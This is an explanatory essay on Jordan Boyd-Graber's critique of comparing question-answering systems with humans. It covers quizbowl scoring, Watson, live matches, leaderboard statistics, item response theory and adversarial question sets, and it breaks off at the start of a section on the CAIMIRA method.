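# Jordan Boyd-Graber on comparing AI systems with human experts

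## Quizbowl, Watson and the first matches against people, 2011 to 2019

Jordan Boyd-Graber is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who works on question answering (QA), the task of correctly answering questions in ordinary language. Since the early 2010s he has argued that most claims of machines beating people at this task rest on badly designed tests. He thinks a fair comparison needs expert opponents, questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones, and a reward for knowing when to answer. A 2020 position paper broadened this into a general criticism of how his field ranks its systems. He acknowledges that the machines have improved, and in 2026 he said that computers had overtaken even skilled humans on raw accuracy.

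Boyd-Graber came to the subject by playing quizbowl, a team trivia game in which players may interrupt a long question as soon as they think they know the answer. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a profile in the university's magazine, follows him from a science boarding school in Arkansas to Caltech and Princeton, where his teams placed fourth at national championships. He had just become an assistant professor when IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, won a televised match of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. "I was jealous about not being involved," he told Carroll. He told Levin (2018), in Maryland Today's *What Is … a Research-Inspired Route to “Jeopardy!”?*, that he had kept trivia and research apart until then because he hadn't realized that trivia could be research. His first paper on quizbowl, *Besting the Quiz Master*, written with colleagues, came out in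 2012. That work led to QANTA, a quizbowl-playing system whose name now stands for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity". A podcast from the University of Maryland (2018) described the project's aim as building systems that researchers can compare fairly with each other and with expert humans. In his draft textbook, *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, Boyd-Graber still calls comparing human and computer ability one of his big interests.

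### A quizbowl question, clue by clue

A quizbowl question is several sentences long. A moderator reads it aloud, and a player may buzz at any word to interrupt and commit to an answer. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) use a question about an opera as their example in *Quizbowl*, a paper on which Boyd-Graber is the senior author.

The first clue is that the librettist, at the premiere, played a character who asks for a glass of wine as his dying wish. To use it, a player has to know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the words and sang the part of Papageno, and neither name appears in the question. In the second clue, the same character is told to ring some bells and summon his love. In the third, a man who falsely claims to have killed a serpent gets a padlock on his mouth. The fourth is the first to name a character, Tamino, who must pass a series of tests. The last sentence offers ten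 points for the title of the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument, which anyone with a passing knowledge of *The Magic Flute* can give.

Players call such a question pyramidal because its clues run from hardest to easiest. How early a player answers correctly therefore measures how much they know. A player who buzzes at the clue about the librettist knows more about this opera than one who needs the clue about the flute. This works only if every clue, including the first, points to a single answer, and the quizbowl community enforces this rule. Players deride questions with misleading openings as "neg bait" (a "neg" is a wrong interruption).

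Suppose that after the padlock a player thinks of *The Magic Flute* and feels 60% sure. Calibration is how well that confidence matches how often the player is right. Over a hundred such moments, a well-calibrated player is right about sixty times. Abstention is declining to answer when unsure. On a test with no penalty for guessing, neither skill affects the score, since a blank scores no more than a wild guess. A quizbowl player chooses between answering and abstaining after every word, and is penalized for choosing wrong.

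### When to buzz

Under the usual American scoring, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5. Let *p* be the chance that the player's current guess is right. If the player ignores the opponent, buzzing scores an average of 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 points, and staying silent scores 0, so buzzing is better when *p* is above one third.

That calculation depends on the player estimating *p* accurately. A player who feels 60% sure expects to gain four points per buzz, but if such guesses are right 20% of the time, each buzz loses two points on average.

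A player can buzz with less confidence against a stronger opponent. A team that interrupts with a wrong answer can't try again, so the other side can wait for the easy clues and collect 10 points at the end. Suppose the opponent will get the question with probability *s* if the player doesn't. Measured by the difference between the two scores, a buzz is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*s*) and silence is worth −10*s*, so buzzing is better when *p* exceeds 1/(3 + 2*s*). That threshold is one third, as before, against an opponent who never knows the answer, a quarter against one with an even chance, and a fifth against a champion who is certain to get it. Silence against the champion already means losing 10 points, so a right answer improves the result by 20 and a wrong one worsens it by only 5.

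All this assumes that a side that doesn't buzz loses the question. If the opponent is slow enough that both sides will hear the final clue and have an equal chance of answering first, waiting is worth zero points on average. An early buzz then has to be right more than 60% of the time to be better than waiting, because a wrong answer loses fifteen points in all.

The program that Rodriguez and colleagues built buzzes when it estimates that its current best guess has a better than one-half chance of being correct, without taking the opponent into account. They point out that a player with perfect foresight would do better by sometimes holding back a known answer, letting the opponent answer wrongly, and then answering for the points.

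### The objection to Watson

*Jeopardy!* also has a buzzer, but contestants may press it only after the host has finished reading the clue. Anyone who presses early is locked out for a fraction of a second. In the 2011 match, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter watched for a light beside the game board that showed when the buzzers were live, while Watson received an electronic signal. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Watson got first pick of the questions while the humans had to "fight over the scraps". Boyd-Graber himself made the same point in 2018, when he told Maryland Today that trivia players regard quizbowl as "a purer form of competition" because *Jeopardy!* also tests players' reflexes on the buzzer.

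Buzzer speed can decide a match between equally knowledgeable contestants. If three contestants each know 80% of the clues, independently of one another, and one of them wins every race to the buzzer, that contestant answers 80 out of a hundred clues and the other two share about 19. Watson did not win every race, so this is an extreme case, but viewers can't tell from the final score how far the real match was from it.

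IBM had a good answer to part of this. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, written before the broadcast, reported that the system performed at the level of human experts in precision and confidence as well as speed. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and a system can raise it by not answering when its confidence is low. Lenchner (2011), in *Knowing what it knows*, described how Watson estimated the probability that each response was correct, and how it had tuned those estimates on thousands of past questions. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, listed accurate confidence estimates among the show's demands, along with broad knowledge and quick answers.

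So IBM had worked on the skill that Boyd-Graber thinks tests should reward, and QANTA's design is partly based on Watson's, with one component that guesses and another that decides whether to buzz. His complaint doesn't dispute IBM's engineering claims. Watson may well have been as good as IBM reported, but Jeopardy! was a poor test of that because when several contestants knew the answer, the fastest to buzz got the clue.

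### The matches

From 2015 Boyd-Graber's group took its systems to live events, often at the national high school quizbowl championship. These are the main results on record:

| Date and place | Computer side | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015, Chicago | QANTA | Four *Jeopardy!* champions | 200–200 tie |
| 2 October 2015, Seattle | QANTA | Ken Jennings | Computer won 300–165 |
| 2016, Dallas | QANTA | Quizbowl veterans | Humans won 345–145 |
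| 2017, Atlanta | QANTA, redesigned | Quizbowl veterans | Computer won 260–215 |
| 13 May 2019, College Park | Students' course projects | Four *Jeopardy!* champions | Humans won 190–160 |

The first match ended in a tie partly because the software could not handle ties and quit instead of playing the tiebreakers. A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *We have not yet developed chair-tossing technology* (2015), names the human team as Kristin Sausville, Colby Burnett, Alex Jacob and Ben Ingram. One commenter wanted to see the machine face experienced quizbowl players and bet that they would "wipe the floor with it", which they did a year later. The University of Maryland's *Media (Year)* page lists the opponents in both Dallas and Atlanta as quizbowl veterans. QANTA lost in Dallas after tying four television champions and beating a fifth.

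The Jennings match drew the most attention. University of Colorado Boulder's *Quiz Bowl robot wins match with Jeopardy champ* gives the score and reports that QANTA had trained on Wikipedia and twenty years of quizbowl questions. (Boyd-Graber was teaching at Boulder at the time.) Farrell (2015), in *What Is … a "Jeopardy!"-worthy Computer*, reports that QANTA took the first seven questions before Jennings scored with the film director Fritz Lang. On the last question, which asked for a Dutch physicist, Jennings gave the wrong name and QANTA answered "natural rubber". Jennings, who had by then lost to both machines, thought that Watson's main advantage had been the buzzer, while QANTA was coming up with answers faster than he could: "It's legit faster than me—as well as knowing more stuff." That is one player's impression of one evening, but Boyd-Graber wanted a contest to separate the same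 two things, pressing the buzzer faster and finding the answer sooner. A computer still buzzes faster than a person, but this matters less when the clues arrive over several sentences and the two sides recognize different ones.

Humans could still win in 2019, when Roger Craig, Monica Thieu, Aaron Lichtig and Sausville beat the computer by 30 points. According to Carroll, the machine kept up with them on plain facts such as an element's melting point. Craig recalled that "squishy questions", which need lateral thinking, sometimes gave it trouble. Carroll identifies the machine as QANTA, but the department's notice from that month, the University of Maryland's *Four Jeopardy! champions competed against CMSC 470 Natural Language Processing Students’* (2019), identifies the opponents as final projects from Boyd-Graber's undergraduate course. A win over student coursework is weak evidence of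 what the best systems of 2019 could do.

The result is weak evidence even about the coursework. At ten points a question, two questions going the other way would have reversed it. Craig guessed that his team would have won "maybe 60% of the time" over repeated matches. If he was right, distinguishing his team from an evenly matched one would take roughly two hundred matches at the usual statistical standards. Maryland Today has credited Boyd-Graber's technology with the edge over more than a dozen matches since 2012, but the software and opponents changed over that period, so the matches don't form a single experiment. Jennings also played alone in a game designed for teams.

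A live match tests a system on new questions against named experts, in public, where nobody can quietly drop the embarrassing answers. The 145–345 defeat was large enough to be meaningful. But a match shows much less about why a system wins. In the 2018 interview, Boyd-Graber called computers "good memorizers". He said QANTA had learned to associate the name Ignaz Pleyel with Brahms, but would fail if the question replaced the name with "a 19th-century pianist and composer". An audience that heard only the original question would credit the machine with knowing about music. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Boyd-Graber, are similarly cautious about their 2017 victory. They write that it seems to fit the familiar story of machines improving until they beat skilled humans, but "it is far from the whole story".

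### The 2019 case for incremental question answering

Holding two hundred matches is impractical, but researchers can use recordings of people playing. The group had built the first website for playing quizbowl online, and after they closed it, members of the quizbowl community built a successor. On the new site, 89,477 players practised about 5.1 million times on past tournament questions, and the site logged each player's answer and the word at which they buzzed. Rodriguez and colleagues kept 3.9 million of these records. They contrasted this data, which comes from people who care about the game, with the common practice of using one paid online worker's accuracy to represent human performance. That practice hides how much people's ability varies and may understate how well they can do.

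The paper mainly argues that researchers should test QA systems incrementally, revealing each question word by word. A conventional test shows only whether the answer was right, while an incremental test on a pyramidal question also shows how much of the question the system needed. Because the last clues are easy for both computers and people, nearly everyone scores something, and a small improvement shows up as a buzz a few words earlier.

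To turn this into a number without a live opponent, the group defined "expected wins". Let *t* be the fraction of the question revealed so far, *N* the number of recorded human plays, and *N_t* the number in which the player had already answered correctly by *t*. Then

π(*t*) = 1 − *N_t*/*N*

is the chance that a typical player has not yet got there. A curve fitted to the records starts at 1, is still about 0.79 halfway through, and drops to about 0.39 at the end. (The equation as printed omits a leading 1, without which the curve would start at zero.) For each question a system earns π(*t*) at the point where its best guess becomes right and stays right, and it earns nothing if that never happens. A system that settles on the answer halfway through one question, at the very end of another and never on a third scores (0.79 + 0.39 + 0)/3, or about 0.39. It would beat a typical player to the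 answer on roughly two questions in five.

Expected wins can differ between systems with nearly the same accuracy. Two of the paper's neural networks, a recurrent network and one based on Google's BERT language model, answered 46.4% and 47.0% of the test questions correctly after seeing the full text. Their expected wins were 23.3% and 31.6%, because the BERT system tended to find the answer sooner.

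Those figures assume a perfect buzzer, one that always identifies when the guess is right. Another experiment dropped that assumption. The group kept the recurrent network as the guesser and changed only the part that controls when to buzz. A rule that buzzed when the network's confidence passed a fixed threshold gave expected wins of 1.3%, because the network was badly overconfident and kept interrupting with wrong answers. A second network, trained to predict when the guesses were reliable, raised the figure to 30.2%. A perfect buzzer would have raised it to 50.2%. These differences, all with the same guesser, are the best early evidence for Boyd-Graber's view that a test that ignores calibration leaves out a large part of what makes an answerer good.

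A high expected wins score does not mean that a system would beat experts, because the typical player in the records is much weaker than the veterans who won in Dallas. That player buzzes after hearing 65% of a question and is right about 60% of the time. The group also found that, on the most-played questions, the curve gives too much credit for very early buzzes. The best system in the paper, a simple search program that matched keywords against old questions, answered only 54.5% of test questions correctly after seeing every clue. It also had the highest expected wins, at 38.8%.

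## The case against leaderboards and careless human baselines, 2019 to 2021

In 2018 several news outlets reported that machines could read better than people. One headline said that an Alibaba model "tops humans in reading comprehension", and Newsweek warned in its headline that this put "millions of jobs at risk". The reports were about SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers each question by copying a few words from it. According to Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I*, the human baseline (the human score with which a system's score is compared) was 82.3% and the best system had reached 82.1% by the end of 2017, so a very small improvement was enough to make news.

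SQuAD's human baseline came from crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small sums. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues describe the method in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). SQuAD's creators collected at least three workers' answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt, and marked it against the others. They paid $9 an hour and suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes. A worker who highlighted a few more words than the others did could lose the point.

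In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019), which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2020, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger turned their objection to such claims into a general argument. Both worked at Google Research at the time, Boyd-Graber alongside his post at Maryland. They see a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their score on a fixed set of questions, as a trivia tournament in which somebody writes questions, contestants answer them, and the organizer declares a winner. Trivia organizers have spent decades learning how to make sure the best player wins, and the builders of question-answering datasets had mostly ignored them.

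Trivia writers play-test their questions by trying to answer them. Anyone who did this with SQuAD would soon notice that a question beginning "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country" needs hardly any reading. A player or a computer can search the paragraph for the two names and copy the third. Play-testing also reveals unfair scoring. SearchQA, a dataset made from old *Jeopardy!* clues, includes one about the man whose article on his riverboat days grew into *Life on the Mississippi*. The reference answer is Mark Twain, and most automatic scoring would reject his real name, Samuel Clemens.

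### Questions that decide the ranking

Suppose two systems take a test of 1,000 questions. Both get the same 700 right and the same 150 wrong, so the other 150 decide which system comes first. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger use the term "effective dataset proportion", or ρ, for the share of questions that help decide a ranking, which is 0.15 here. The most useful questions are those a system has about an even chance of answering correctly.

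Mistakes in the reference answers also lower ρ, especially when they fall on the questions that would have separated the systems. The paper compares two imaginary datasets in which 16% of the reference answers are wrong. In the one where the mistakes fall mostly on those questions, ρ is only 0.16. The two authors suspected that real datasets had this problem, because in 2019 people and computers often struggled with the same questions.

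They ran a simulation to find out how long a test needs to be. For a test of *N* questions, they drew each system's score at random as the number of successes in ρ*N* tries, then looked for the smallest *N* at which the better system came out ahead 95% of the time. They report that about 2,500 questions are enough if all of them discriminate, but about 15,000 are needed if three quarters do not.

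A standard approximation gives nearly the same results without a simulation. If the two systems have an average accuracy of *a* on the discriminative questions and differ by Δ, then

ρ*N* ≈ 5.4 × *a*(1 − *a*)/Δ².

For systems that get about half of these questions right, that is 1.35/Δ². Separating two systems two percentage points apart takes about 3,400 discriminative questions, and a one-point gap takes about 13,500. The formula also means that a test with a quarter of the ρ needs four times as many questions, which would be 10,000 rather than 15,000. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

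All these sizes are also rough because the simulation draws the two scores independently, whereas real systems answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Comparing them question by question would use this overlap and need a shorter test. Still, real data supported the general worry. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite a 2003 analysis by Ellen Voorhees, which found that the questions from a government-run QA evaluation in 2002 couldn't reliably separate systems less than seven points apart.

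Tournament editors deal with the problem by "focusing on the bubble", which means spending most of their time on the questions they expect to decide the result. The paper also puts quizbowl's ρ at nearly 1, because a pyramidal question can separate players at any clue. That is plausible, but the paper reports no measurement of ρ.

### Estimating skill and difficulty together

To work out ρ, a test's builders have to know which questions discriminate. Educational testers have long had a method for this, item response theory (IRT), which estimates the skill of the answerers and the difficulty of the questions together. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), a paper with Boyd-Graber as its last author, applied it to a leaderboard. In their fullest one-skill version, the chance that answerer *j* gets question *i* right is

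*p* = λᵢ / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))).

Here θ is the answerer's skill and β is the question's difficulty. When they are equal and λ is 1, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discriminability γ sets how sharply that chance rises with skill. The feasibility λ caps it for questions that even the best answerers often miss, perhaps because the reference answer is wrong.

The paper imagines two contestants, Ken with a skill of 4 and Burt with a skill of 2. With γ and λ both set to 1, the formula gives these chances:

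| Question | Ken | Burt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (β = 0.5) | 97.1% | 81.8% | 15.3 points |
| Medium (β = 2.5) | 81.8% | 37.8% | 44.0 points |
| Hard (β = 6.5) | 7.6% | 1.1% | 6.5 points |

The medium question best distinguishes Ken from Burt. Doubling its γ would widen the gap to 68 points. If γ were negative, Burt would do better than Ken, which usually means something is wrong with the question.

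The method estimates these numbers from a grid of who got which questions right, by finding the skills and difficulties that best explain it. Rodriguez and colleagues used the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, with 161 systems and 11,873 questions. They hid a tenth of the responses and found that IRT predicted them better than simpler statistical models did. Rankings by estimated skill also varied less between samples of questions than rankings by plain accuracy did. The researchers call this improvement modest, and it was largest when the samples were small.

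They also tested ways of choosing questions when reference answers are expensive. Under IRT with λ fixed at 1, the information a question gives about an answerer is γ²*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. A question that a system has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives about a fifth as much. When there were few questions, choosing them by information or discriminability ranked new systems better than choosing at random. Choosing the hardest questions did worse than choosing at random.

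IRT also helped find mistakes. The group inspected sixty questions and found far more errors among those with negative discriminability. One question was marked unanswerable although the paragraph contained the answer. The sample was small, though, and the three authors who checked it agreed only modestly with one another. The group describes the whole study as a proof of concept on one dataset. The method also requires every system's answer to every question, which often only a leaderboard's organizers have.

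Other researchers have since applied the method to large language models. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reports that 100 well-chosen examples per scenario are enough to estimate a model's score to within about 2% on average. That saves a great deal of computing, but the error is too large to rank models that are a point apart.

### Right answers marked wrong

A discriminative question doesn't help if the scoring fails to credit correct answers. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger compared two strong entries on the original SQuAD, XLNet and a later version called XLNet-123. The later version led by almost four points, 98 to 94, on F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. They read 100 of the cases in which XLNet-123 had won. About two thirds of those wins were spurious: in 56 the two answers were essentially the same, in seven the reference answers had left out a correct one,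 and in five the question was bad.

One question was what kind of vote the European Parliament needs to block a proposal. "A majority of all MEPs" is as good an answer as the reference answer, "majority", but it scores zero on exact match and 0.4 on F1, because three of its four counted words are extra. An answer to another question left out something important and still scored 0.57.

The two authors read only XLNet-123's wins, and XLNet presumably had some spurious wins too, so it doesn't follow that two thirds of the four-point lead was false. They say the exact proportions aren't the point.

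A later and larger check came from EfficientQA, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 for accurate QA systems that took up little computer memory. Its questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, had three people rate each answer from the leading systems. Microsoft's entry matched a reference answer 54.0% of the time, just ahead of a Facebook entry at 53.9%, but the raters judged 67.4% of Facebook's answers definitely correct and only 65.8% of Microsoft's. The top two systems in the 500-megabyte class also changed places under human rating. In a sample of fifty questions on which the raters had accepted an answer that the automatic scoring rejected, the most common reason was that the answer meant the same as the reference answer but was worded differently,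 as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE".

Ambiguous questions are harder to fix. Natural Questions includes a search for what year "the us hockey team" won the Olympics, with 1960 and 1980 as the reference answers. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and the question doesn't rule out field hockey. A system gets the point only if its answer fits the annotators' assumptions. Quizbowl writers try to prevent such confusion. In a question about the television doctor Gregory House, they tell players that he is "not Sherlock Holmes" before giving his address as 221B.

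Boyd-Graber and Börschinger feared that ambiguity would distort rankings, but the evidence from EfficientQA is fairly reassuring. Min and colleagues rescored the systems using only the questions that no rater had called ambiguous, roughly half of the total. They report that the overall rankings stayed the same, although second and third place swap in their table by less than a point. Ambiguity can make a system's accuracy look much too low without changing its rank, which is a bigger problem for comparing systems with people than for a leaderboard.

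When players dispute a ruling at a major quizbowl tournament, the officials write a summary that both sides accept and send it, without names, to outside experts. The position paper proposes a similar protest process for QA. Everyone would submit systems at the same time, the organizers would reveal the questions and answers, and the entrants could protest before anyone computed the scores. This would require a new, smaller test set every year. In the paper's simulation, a smaller test can separate closely matched systems only if nearly all its questions distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones, so the plan depends on very good question writing.

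### How SQuAD 2.0 scores abstention

SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer, and systems were supposed to decline them. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger object that a correct abstention adds as much to the overall score as a fully correct answer. If half of a hundred questions are unanswerable, a system that correctly answers 45 of the answerable questions and declines 35 of the others scores 80. A system that correctly answers 35 and declines 45 gets the same score, although the first is better at finding answers and the second is better at declining.

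Unlike quizbowl, SQuAD 2.0 does not penalize wrong guesses at answerable questions, and abstaining means judging that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer rather than admitting that one doesn't know it. The position paper recommends reporting each skill separately even when a single score decides the winner. It praises a 2018 fact-checking contest for doing this, which let readers see that the most precise system came fourth overall.

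### Picking the right humans

The position paper ends with the choice of human opponents. It borrows a participant's point from a 2019 workshop that a system better than the average person at brain surgery isn't superhuman at it. The average person can't do brain surgery at all, so beating them doesn't show how good people can be. Likewise, according to the paper, beating "a distracted crowdworker" is not the final goal of QA. Experts are also worth finding, it adds, because they can point out what is wrong with the questions.

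A crowdworker may do badly from lack of skill or lack of effort. Better pay and more time might help someone who is rushing, but they won't help someone who doesn't know who wrote the libretto of *The Magic Flute*. The surgery comparison therefore fits knowledge questions better than it fits SQuAD. Most literate adults can find a phrase in a paragraph, and SQuAD's human score probably suffered more from haste and strict marking than from a shortage of experts. The right opponents also depend on the claim, so anyone who says that software threatens millions of jobs should compare that software with the people who do those jobs.

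Declerck and colleagues, who were not part of Boyd-Graber's group, reached much the same conclusion in 2023. They examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them, but on most of the tasks the people behind that baseline had answered only a sample of the systems' questions. On one task of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100, or 3% of the test. They scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%, but a score from 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. Workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour. Some reference answers were also wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable shampoo, but the question of whether it is bad to wash hair with it has "true" as its official answer.

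They conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability. They add that nobody could claim people were better either, because the experiments to show it were also missing. Boyd-Graber's criticism has the same limit. Showing that a baseline is careless removes a reason to believe that machines have won, but it doesn't show that people would win a fair test.

Some evaluators now want developers to report the details that these baselines often lacked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and how much time they had. This suggests that the criticism has become mainstream, though the proposal doesn't show how many developers follow the standard.

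### EfficientQA against trivia teams

EfficientQA gave Boyd-Graber and his co-organizers a chance to pick better opponents. They advertised to trivia enthusiasts on social media and chose five teams of up to eight players. Each question had up to three phases, with more resources for both sides in each:

| Phase | Humans | Computer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One player buzzes from memory | System of up to 500 megabytes | 3 |
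| 2 | Team talks for 30 seconds | System of up to 6 gigabytes | 2 |
| 3 | Team talks, with search results | No size limit | 1 |

The humans went first on odd-numbered questions and the computers on even ones. If neither side was right, the question moved to the next phase. A human judge researched the answers, so neither side lost a point for wording.

In the preliminary round, each team played for an hour against the organizers' baseline systems, which were much weaker than the contest's eventual winners. Only two of the five teams won. The best team, which included several professors and trivia champions, won by 0.4 points per question, and another won by 0.1. The other three lost by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

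These numbers support Boyd-Graber's argument about human baselines better than the surgery comparison does. All five teams were enthusiasts who had applied to play, yet the best and worst differed by a full point per question. An organizer who invited only the worst team could have announced that the machines had won, even though the best team comfortably beat the same systems. An hour of play is short, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the order of the middle three teams may not mean much.

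The best team then played the winning systems in a final of fifty questions. Min and colleagues report that most questions ended in the first phase, where the humans had a distinct advantage, and that the computers had a slight advantage in the second. They give no overall score. According to the University of Maryland's *NeurIPS 2020 Efficient QA* page, the humans led early and the computers then made a comeback. Only four questions reached the third phase, where the humans gave the only correct answer, identifying Ethiopia's second-largest city by working through the Ethiopian cities they knew.

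The advantage in the first phase is hard to interpret because the human players played the smallest systems. The organizers had also removed the most ambiguous questions and made sure that history, literature and philosophy were represented, which left less room for sport and popular culture. These changes made the match fairer and more interesting, but they probably suited trivia players, and they moved the questions further from what people type into Google.

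### The objection that users don't ask trivia

A search engine company could reasonably wonder why it should care about quizbowl, since people who type a question usually don't know the answer and don't arrange their clues from hardest to easiest. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger concede that the trivia community doesn't understand what real users need, and that software will have to cope with badly worded questions. They want tests to account for this ambiguity, for example by rewarding a system that asks what the user meant.

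Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber reply more fully in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021), where they argue that researchers study QA for two different reasons and often don't say which. Under what they call the Cranfield paradigm, a good system satisfies its users, and researchers test systems on fixed collections of typical requests. It is named after the English university where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared library card indexes. Under the Manchester paradigm, the person asking already knows the answer and wants to learn how capable the answerer is. That name refers partly to Alan Turing, who proposed his test of machine intelligence while at Manchester, and partly to the television quiz *University Challenge*, which was made there.

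On this view, the objection applies to products but not to contests. Boyd-Graber and his coauthor admit that carefully written trivia is unlikely to change how a smart assistant answers, and they suggest that Watson's commercial troubles may have come partly from moving between the paradigms. But the headline claim that a machine reads better than people is about ability, and a collection of typical searches is a poor test of ability if most of the searches are easy.

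Their case for trivia is weaker where they praise quiz competitions as remarkably efficient, noting that the world accepted Watson as smarter than Jennings and Rutter after 122 answers. The public's acceptance is poor evidence that the test was sound. By the formula above, even 122 perfectly discriminative questions could reliably separate only contestants who were about ten points apart, and Boyd-Graber had complained that the buzzer helped decide that match.

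In the reply, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber also leave open how much a trivia contest reveals about intelligence in general. Like Turing, they decline to define intelligence, and they suggest refining the idea through increasingly difficult QA challenges. In his draft textbook, Boyd-Graber calls Turing's test the most durable definition of an intelligent computer, but a contentious one that "is built on deception".

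## Testing GPT-4-era models against trivia experts, 2023 to early 2025

An adversarial question is written to be hard for machines but fair to people. Boyd-Graber's group began collecting them in 2018, soon after computers started beating expert teams at ordinary quizbowl. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) describe the tool they built for writing these questions in *Trick Me If You Can*. As a writer typed, the tool displayed a question-answering system's five best guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced them. The writer could rewrite the question until the system failed.

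In the paper's example, an author starts a question about Brahms by saying that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer the pieces on which he based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answers correctly at the word "composer". Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the author replaces it with a description of him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system answers Chopin.

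The project collected 1,213 adversarial questions from 115 authors. To check that the questions were still fair, the group mixed sixty of them with sixty from a high school national championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right, a difference that could be due to chance, and they buzzed earlier on the adversarial ones. A system from Studio Ousia had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on forty adversarial questions.

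These questions later became easier for AI systems. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) report in *GRACE* that GPT-4 answered 80% of them correctly after seeing only 60% of the clues.

### Does adversarial writing favor people?

Suppose a person and a machine each know the answers to 70% of questions, independently of each other. If a writer keeps only the questions that the machine misses, the machine scores zero and the person still scores 70%. That gap doesn't show which of them knows more. QANTA openly selected for such a gap in the rules of its *2023 Human vs. Computer Open*, which gave writers up to 25 points out of 100 for "questions where humans outperform AI".

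But ordinary quizbowl questions aren't neutral either. Their writers choose early clues that few people know, and a computer can easily store every aria in every opera. Wallace and colleagues point out that the word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program can answer those with a single rule. They also tested whether questions written to fool one program would fool others. Questions written against a search program also fooled a neural network that the question writers had never seen, cutting its accuracy from 54.1% to 32.4%. But questions written against a different neural network barely affected the search program.

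Adversarial questions can show what machines in general do badly, if systems the writers weren't targeting also get them wrong. They are a poor way to decide whether people or machines are better overall.

Writing the questions also became harder as the machines improved. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, analyzed 184 questions from the 2023 competition, which eight human teams and four systems, including ChatGPT, tried to answer. No machine could answer 163 of the questions, but no human team could answer 73 of those either. Some writers had resorted to vague clues, such as a film featuring "one of the most popular and well-known icons in video games". Of the questions by experienced trivia writers, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of those by college students.

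### AdvScore

In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed AdvScore, a measure of whether a set of questions is still harder for machines than for people. It builds on item response theory, which Boyd-Graber's group had applied to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard in 2021.

The calculation starts with the people of above-average skill and the models of above-average skill. Let θ_H and θ_M be the average skill of each group, β the question's difficulty, and γ its discriminability. With σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the margin between people and models is

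μ = σ(γ(θ_H − β)) − σ(γ(θ_M − β)),

and the question's score is

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ)/(1 + δ).

Here κ is a bonus for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. The paper's integral for κ simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−γ). The discount δ measures how much the most skilled people vary in their chances of answering correctly. A question scores 0.35 if skilled people have a 70% chance of answering it correctly, skilled models have a 50% chance, κ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1. A set's score is the average over its questions, and a negative score means the set is easier for models than for people.

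| Question set | Margin (μ) | AdvScore, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, from the 2023 competition | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2, claims to fact-check | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The group recalculated the scores as new models came out. *Trick Me If You Can* was the most adversarial set in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. GPT-4 could answer most of its questions, but the score was still positive in 2024 because the pool of ten models included several much weaker ones.

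The discount is meant to penalize ambiguous questions, but the formula as written doesn't do this well. When a right answer is mostly luck, γ is close to zero and everyone's estimated chance is close to one half. The experts then hardly differ, so δ is close to zero too. Such a question still scores low, but only because the margin disappears.

A bigger problem is that the two sets were answered by different kinds of people. Eight teams of trivia experts, along with crowdworkers, answered AdvQA, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. One response, when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, was "No idea". Bamboogle is probably easy for models, but some of the gap between the two sets may come from its weaker human opponents. Boyd-Graber had criticized other people's baselines for the same problem. Sung and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, which is that AdvScore does not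 account for how confident the models are.

### CAIMIRA: several skills instead of one

Basic IRT rates each answerer on a single skill, so it can't represent a person who is better than a model at literature and worse at history. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) extended IRT to several skills with a method called CAIMIRA (pronounced "chimera").

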